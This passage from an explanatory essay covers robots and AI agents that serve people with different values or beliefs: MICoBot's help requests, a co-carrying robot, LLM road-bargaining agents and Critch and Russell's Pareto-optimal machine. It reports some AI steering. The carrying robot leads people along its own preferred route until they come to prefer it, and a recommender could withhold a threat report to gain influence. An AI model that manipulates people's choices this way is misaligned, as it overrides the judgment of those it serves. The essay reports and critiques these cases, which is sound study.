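The human-effort factor α, which was 10 in the tests with real people, is how many times more the human's time counts than the robot's. The robot also estimates p, the chance that the person will agree to help. If a step takes a person 6 seconds and p is 0.8, asking for help counts as 75 seconds of the robot's time, so the robot should do the step itself if it can finish in less than that. If p drops to 0.05, the figure rises to 1,200 seconds and the robot will almost always avoid asking. In one session, p fell to 0.05 after two refusals, then recovered to 0.8 after the robot explained that it couldn't use scissors and the person agreed to help.

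Participants sat on a sofa in a mock apartment and could do their own work while the robot opened and poured out a package, assembled a toy car or packed a gift box with them. Each person also worked with a robot run by a language model that had much of the same information, including α.

| Average result | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 78% | 28% |
| Steps completed | 94% | 58% |
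| Share of steps done by the human | 40% | 18% |
| Human effort per task | 94 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Requests accepted at first | 55% | 70% |
| Requests accepted after negotiation | 86% | 75% |
| Participants who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

Some of the negotiation involved compromise on both sides. One participant told the robot to open a package itself, then agreed to open it if the robot fetched the scissors. But MICoBot also succeeded by getting people to do more of the work. Yu and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to accounting for what it could not do, whereas the language model kept assigning itself impossible steps. In the simulations, being able to ask for help mattered far more than predicting whether the person would agree. Preventing the robot from starting a conversation cut the success rate from 64 to 5 percent, while removing its estimate of the person's willingness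 cut it only to 63 percent.

People could request or refuse particular steps, and the robot treated these requests as constraints where it could. They could not change α, which was the same for everyone. A tired person who wanted their time to count for more than ten times the robot's would have to refuse steps repeatedly.

**The carrying robot.** In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025) model a person and a robot carrying an object past obstacles. Both care about distance and the risk of collision, with the same weights, but the person may misjudge both. The robot leads at first. Whenever the team heads for a gap that the person may not want, the robot adds the probability of this to a running total g, which represents the person's discomfort. The person's stubbornness is

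φ = φ₀ × exp(g/η)

where φ₀ is the starting value and η is the person's tolerance. While φ is at most 1, the robot leads and minimises a weighted sum, with share φ for the human's estimated cost and 1 − φ for its own. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows the human for the rest of the task.

Suppose φ₀ is 0.5 and the robot keeps heading for a gap that the person dislikes with probability 0.7. The robot yields after 5 steps if the tolerance is 5, and after 15 steps if it is 15. It would learn of the person's dislike sooner from a complaint, but the model assumes that the pair do not communicate directly.

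Twenty people helped set the model's parameters. They looked at maps and said how likely they would be to choose each route, then watched videos of a route in progress and said when they would stop following. Mahmud and colleagues then simulated the carrying. The method lowered the team's cost by 1 to 3 percent for people with low tolerance and by 6 to 22 percent for people with high tolerance, compared with letting the human lead throughout.

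That cost uses the robot's measure of distance and risk, so a lower number partly reflects the robot getting its way. In one environment, the robot led tolerant people so far along its preferred route that, by the time it was ready to yield, they preferred that route too. The robot had in effect changed the disagreement point by moving the team. This helps if the person was misjudging the risk, but if they had a good reason to prefer the other route, it would have taken away a choice they cared about. The study did not measure how people felt about being led, and nobody has yet tested the method with a real load.

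In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had one copy of the language model Gemma 3 12B bargain for all the automated vehicles on a road and another copy bargain for all the human-driven ones. In each round, each agent chose a private target and then publicly claimed a share of the road. They reached a deal as soon as their public claims added up to no more than 100 percent. Each extra round reduced the value of the result by 10 percent. If they had no deal after five rounds, each side got a share in proportion to its traffic.

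The agents' instructions made a large difference. The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division:

| Instructions | Trials that ended in agreement | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 32% | 3.8 |
| Only the human-driven side fair | 55% | 2.8 |
| Only the automated side fair | 84% | 1.8 |
| Both fair | 99% | 1.1 |

Fair agents agreed almost every time but often left road unused. Only 73 percent of trials between two fair agents ended in a deal that used more than 80 percent of the road. Two aggressive agents rarely agreed, but when they did, they used 96 percent of the road on average.

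The deals between aggressive agents partly fit bargaining theory. Suppose there are seven automated vehicles for every two human-driven ones. The default gives the automated side 78 percent of the road, its proportional share, but waiting five rounds for it destroys about a third of its value. The Nash solution splits the saving from an immediate deal equally, which gives the automated side 68 percent and the human-driven side 32 percent. The smaller group should therefore get more than its proportional share. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that automated vehicles got about 5 percentage points more than their proportional share when in the minority and about 9 points less when in the majority.

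The agents also bargained poorly in other ways. In one trial with that mix of traffic, the automated side lowered its claim from 85 to 65 percent over five rounds, while the human-driven side raised its claim from 30 to 50 percent. The claims totaled 115 percent in every round, so the default applied and the human-driven side got 22 percent. A final claim of 35 percent would have been compatible with the automated side's 65.

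The agents could also use information to defend their claims. When only the human-driven side was supposed to be fair, removing both agents' background knowledge about traffic and safety raised the agreement rate from 55 to 70 percent. With that knowledge, the agent for human drivers argued that these drivers were entitled to more space because their reactions are slow and variable. That argument may well be correct. However, no human drivers took part, and another language model might bargain differently.

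## When the human and the robot also hold different beliefs

The compromises described so far apply when the human and the robot expect the same injuries and delays from each policy. When they don't, a disagreement about the facts can be mistaken for a disagreement about how to weigh injuries against delays.

Suppose the drone estimates the probability of a threat at 0.55, but the soldier thinks it is 0.40. The soldier's weight on health, w, is 0.7, so the soldier will enter unprotected if the probability seems lower than 0.43, and therefore does so here. An observer who assumes that the soldier also believes 0.55 will calculate that entering unprotected makes sense only if 5.5w is less than 10(1 − w), which would put w below 0.645.

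This mistake can make the robot's later advice wrong. Suppose the robot settles on a weight of 0.63 and adopts it. At a site where the soldier and the robot both put the probability at 0.50, the soldier wants the armour, but the robot's threshold is now 0.59, so it advises against it. The robot has treated a doubt about one site as a lasting preference. It has also missed the easy remedy of showing the soldier the drone's data.

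### Telling beliefs and weights apart

Watching more choices of the same type may not help. If b is the probability that the soldier gives to a threat, the soldier uses the armour when

b × w/(1 − w) > 1

The soldier's choice depends only on their belief multiplied by the rate at which they trade health for time. Suppose a soldier discounts every drone reading by 27 percent, so that a reading of 0.55 becomes a belief of 0.40. With w = 0.7, this soldier makes the same choice at every site as one who trusts the drone and has w = 0.63. Their choices still match if the armoured robot's speed changes. The two soldiers can even make mistakes equally often, if the one who trusts the drone chooses slightly less consistently.

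Other questions and observations do separate them:

| Test | Doubts the drone, w = 0.7 | Trusts the drone, w = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how likely a threat is at this site | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Ask whether to spend 10 units of time to avoid a certain loss of 5 units of health | Yes | No |
| Give convincing evidence that the probability is 0.55 | Switches to the armour | Still enters |

Asking about a certain loss tests the weight most directly because beliefs about threats don't affect the answer. If the soldier doubts the drone at only one site, choices elsewhere can also reveal the problem. If the soldier uses the armour at a site where everybody agrees that the chance of a threat is 0.50, w must be at least 0.667, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it is below 0.645.

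Most inverse reinforcement learning methods cannot distinguish mistaken beliefs from different rewards, because they assume that people know how their actions affect the world. In experiments in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a standard algorithm with this assumption learned the wrong rewards from users with mistaken beliefs, but learned accurate rewards once it used a separate estimate of those beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) proposes estimating the person's rewards and beliefs together with the true behaviour of the world.

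People may also plan with a simpler model than the one they believe. To save effort, a soldier might treat every reading below 0.5 as safe. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) has the observer infer this simplified model along with the reward. All these methods need tasks in which beliefs and rewards affect behaviour differently. The choice between entering and using the armour is not such a task, so the robot would still have to ask a question like the one about a certain loss.

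### A cake that two people want

Some differences in belief remain after discussion. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes shared probabilities. Critch and Russell prove a more general theorem for a machine that serves two principals with different beliefs.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it decides.

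An even split is worth 20 to each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to whoever predicted its colour, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, though they can't both be right about their chances.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two expected utilities cannot carry out this policy. The colour doesn't change what the cake is worth to anyone, so, ties aside, such a robot does the same thing whether it sees red or green:

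| Alice's fixed share | What the robot does | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |

At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice would then never get more than half the cake, so she could not expect more than 20. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

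### How the weights change

The theorem says that a Pareto-optimal machine multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability which that principal gave to what the machine has observed. After each observation, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, o is everything the machine has observed, and a is everything it has done. P₁ and E₁ are probabilities and averages under the first principal's beliefs, and U₁ is that principal's utility. The formula is recursive because the averages are computed assuming that the machine will follow the same rule at every later step.

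The result follows from the earlier argument about Pareto-optimal policies:

1. Before the machine starts, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some fixed weights. Each principal's average uses that principal's own beliefs.
2. Each average is a sum over everything the machine might observe. Every term is the probability of a series of observations multiplied by the expected utility after it.
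3. The machine can decide separately what to do after each series, so it should maximise the terms for the series it actually observes. In those terms, each weight is multiplied by the probability that the principal gave to the series.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, which is above two-thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60 percent sure of their colour, Alice's share of the weight would have risen only to 60 percent and the robot would have split the cake. Both would expect to do better with the split, since a 60 percent chance of a whole cake is worth only 18, less than a certain half.

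When the principals have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights never changes. This gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

The procedure resembles settling a bet. Two people who disagree about a singer's birth year can bet 100 dollars on it, and whoever holds the money then needs to know the year. Similarly, Alice gives up cake in a case she considers unlikely in return for more cake in a case she considers likely. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, explains that a policy is not yet Pareto-optimal if both principals would still like the machine to settle another bet.

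The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating. The machine acts as if it were unsure whether it is in Alice's world, where only her utility counts, or Bob's, where only his does. But while an ordinary Bayesian would use a successful prediction only to revise beliefs, this machine also gives the better predictor more control over its goals.

### Losing influence in a dangerous town

Suppose a soldier expects threats at 40 percent of sites and a commander expects them at 55 percent. They start with equal weights in the recommender's objective, and neither changes their estimate during the mission. Each threat the recommender finds multiplies the soldier's weight by 0.40 and the commander's by 0.55. Each safe site multiplies them by 0.60 and 0.45, respectively.

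| Sites searched | Threats found | Soldier's share | Commander's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 32% | 68% |
| 50 | 30 | 2% | 98% |

The soldier has lost nearly all influence over how much injuries count because the town was more dangerous than expected, which is when that influence would have been most useful. The soldier could rationally have agreed to this in advance, because meeting so many threats seemed very unlikely, but it is a poor way to decide how much someone's injuries matter. If the soldier and the robot had both learned from the mission, their predictions would have grown more alike and the shares would usually have levelled off.

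Economists found the same pattern in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in Pareto-optimal allocations, only people's beliefs and how they discount the future determine who keeps a share of consumption in the long run. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* simulates two equally patient traders who start with equal shares. When half the data came from each trader's model, both models were wrong, but the trader whose model was closer to the truth had 92 percent of consumption on average after 100 rounds.

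Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed its moves failed 20 percent of the time.

When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the relative weight of the principal who expected failures by 0.8. After eight successes, that weight had fallen to 17 percent of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a second run on slippery ice, the first move failed, and the principal who had called failure impossible immediately and permanently lost all influence. Anyone who agrees to use such a machine should therefore avoid giving any possible observation a probability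 of zero.

### Sharing evidence before betting on it

An obvious objection is that the parties should share their evidence before they bet on their beliefs. If the soldier puts the probability at 0.40 only because they haven't seen the drone's scan, the recommender should show them the scan.

Critch and Russell reply that their theorem assumes each principal already knows what the other believes and still doesn't want to change their own beliefs. In a footnote, they relax this assumption to a "persistent disagreement" that the machine has no way to mediate. They leave the problem of helping principals reach that point to future work.

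The reply answers the objection, but it also limits the theorem's use. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) trace differences in belief to different information, different starting assumptions and mistakes in updating, such as overconfidence. Economists have proved that different information alone cannot sustain an openly known disagreement between rational people who started with the same assumptions. If such a disagreement persists, it must come from different starting assumptions or a mistake.

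Critch accepts that the assumption is unrealistic when Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. He suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information. This trade could suit two rival companies, but it would be hard to defend in the search mission, because the recommender would be withholding a threat report until the soldier accepted less influence over injuries.

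Pooling information can matter even when two people agree on a probability. Suppose exactly one of five houses holds a threat. The soldier has ruled out the first two, and the commander has ruled out the third and fourth. Each gives the fifth house a probability of 1/3, which is below both their thresholds, so they agree to enter it unprotected. If they combined their information, they would know that the threat is there. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*.

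### Whether an agreement to bet is worth respecting

Even after pooling their evidence, Alice and Bob can both expect to gain from the cake policy only because their beliefs conflict. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that such an agreement should carry less weight than an ordinary trade. Alice can prefer apples and Bob bananas without either being mistaken, but at least one of them must be wrong about the chance of a red cake. Gilboa and colleagues therefore count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it given their own beliefs and there is at least one belief they could all share under which everyone would still prefer it.

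The cake policy fails this test. If q is the shared probability of red, the policy is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. For both to prefer it to an even split, q would have to be above 2/3 and below 1/3.

The test allows some agreements between people with different beliefs. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur thinks a start-up has a 90 percent chance of success but is unwilling to risk paying for it. An investor puts the chance at 30 percent but is willing to pay in return for half the profit. Both would accept the deal if they shared the entrepreneur's belief, so the deal passes the test.

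Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the harm with two economists who bet 100 dollars on what was inside a pillow. Each was 90 percent sure of winning. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay 50 dollars to replace it. Each expected to gain 35 dollars, but together they would lose 50 dollars whoever won. The cake bet is similarly wasteful, because the two people's utilities total 30 with the bet and 40 without it.

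*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* gives an argument for leaving people free to bet. It considers a regulator who never objects to trades between people with identical beliefs, or to several unrelated trades of this kind put together. If the regulator accepts two unrelated trades as a pair, it must also accept each one separately. The only policy that meets all three conditions is to permit every trade. This is a good argument against letting a regulator decide which of other people's contracts to allow, but it is less persuasive for a designer deciding what a robot should do by default. The designer has to choose some policy anyway, and Alice and Bob could still bet with their own money.

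The theorem's other premise, that principals will insist on Pareto optimality, is also open to doubt. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

### Honesty and commitment

The machine also needs to know what the principals believe. The same reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, or would want to. Another reviewer thought that principals would have no reason to cheat, because accurate predictions earn influence.

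In the cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her beliefs. Suppose Bob reports his honestly, but Alice claims to be only 50 percent sure of red. If the cake is red, her share of the weight rises to 83 percent and she gets all of the cake. If it is green, her share falls only to 36 percent, so the robot splits the cake. The lie raises her expected utility from 27 to 29 by her true beliefs and lowers Bob's from 27 to 18 by his. Bob would do better if the robot always split the cake. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems that a complete theory would have to solve.

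Both principals must also keep to the policy after one of them has lost the bet. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob loses and has a strong reason to demand half. If the loser can always force an even split, the policy is worth only 20 to each and the advantage of betting disappears. Critch and Russell say that their approach could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals honour the contract after its bets are settled.

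Desai and colleagues tracked the losing principal's expected reward during their test. This principal, who wanted goal 2, expected a good chance of success until the agent turned away, and then the expected reward fell sharply. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The soldier in the search mission can end it at any site by ignoring the recommender.

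A minimum share for each side would make leaving less tempting, but it would also limit the bets. If neither Alice's share nor Bob's could fall below 35 percent, the robot would always split the cake. For the soldier, it seems reasonable to give up the gains from betting in order to keep a say over injuries.

### Whether a robot can be one of the bettors

A recommender that represents nobody has nothing to bet, so its probability of 0.55 is just evidence for the soldier to consider. If the evidence is sound, the recommender should combine this probability with the soldier's weight of 0.7 and advise using the armour.

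The theorem can apply when the robot represents a commander, but the result depends on which beliefs the designer assigns to the commander. If the designer uses the drone's forecasts, and they are better than the soldier's, the commander will gain influence throughout the mission just by owning better equipment. Good forecasts are a reason to use the drone's probabilities, but they don't show that the commander is right about how many minutes an injury is worth.

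Under the theorem, whoever better predicts what the machine will observe gains more control over it, even if those observations are unimportant. In Critch's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree only about whether the robot's sensors will give the cake a red or a green tint. An engineer who knew the camera would predict the tint correctly. In a contract between a manufacturer and a customer, the same rule could steadily shift control to the manufacturer.

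### Combining beliefs and values separately

The alternative is to give the group one set of beliefs and one set of values. Mongin proved in 1995 that a group with its own expected-utility preferences cannot satisfy the full Pareto condition when individuals' beliefs differ. Critch and Russell keep the condition and have the machine evaluate each principal's utility using that principal's beliefs. Most later work in economics weakens the condition instead. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) applied it only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities, and concluded that the group should average both utilities and beliefs.

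Averaging beliefs causes trouble when new evidence arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows this with two gentlemen, A and B, who are considering a duel. There are three possibilities: A is stronger, B is stronger, or B has a better weapon. A gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, while B gives 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that B does not have a better weapon.

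| Order of steps | Ordinary average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Combine beliefs, then update | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Update beliefs, then combine | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The numbers are the group's probability that A is stronger. With the ordinary average, the answer depends on the order of the steps. A geometric average multiplies the probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1, and it gives the same answer in either order. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, a group that always updates by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum.

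The figure of 0.83 shows how this relates to the cake. A gave the news a probability of 0.90 and B gave it 0.30, so updating the ordinary average puts three-quarters of the weight on A's beliefs. Critch and Russell's machine would put the same weight on A's utility as well. Dietrich's group keeps the weights on utilities fixed, which means it sometimes overrules everybody. Before the news, for example, both gentlemen want the duel because each expects to win, but the group's combined preferences are against it.

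Pivato and Tchouante go further in separating the two questions. They treat choosing the group's beliefs as a problem of knowledge and choosing the weights on utilities as a problem of ethics, and see no reason for one theorem to solve both. They apply a Pareto condition only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature would still give about even odds that its sixth decimal digit is even. This restricted condition is enough to show that the group should maximise a weighted sum of utilities, but it leaves the group's beliefs open. Pivato (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, reaches a similar conclusion by counting only preferences that remain stable as evidence accumulates.

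In the search mission, this would mean setting the soldier's and commander's shares by agreement and judging the drone's probabilities by its record. If 55 percent of the sites it rated 0.55 held threats, that is a good reason for the recommender to use that number, regardless of whose weights it applies.

Without such a record, the group may not need to settle on one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups that keep a whole set of plausible beliefs, and proposes a condition under which the set must include every combination of the members' beliefs. For the soldier and the drone, the set would run from 0.40 to 0.55. With a merged weight of 0.75, the threshold is 0.33, so the armour is better throughout the range. With a merged weight of 0.65, the threshold is 0.54, so the best advice depends on who is right, and another scan may be worth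 the time.
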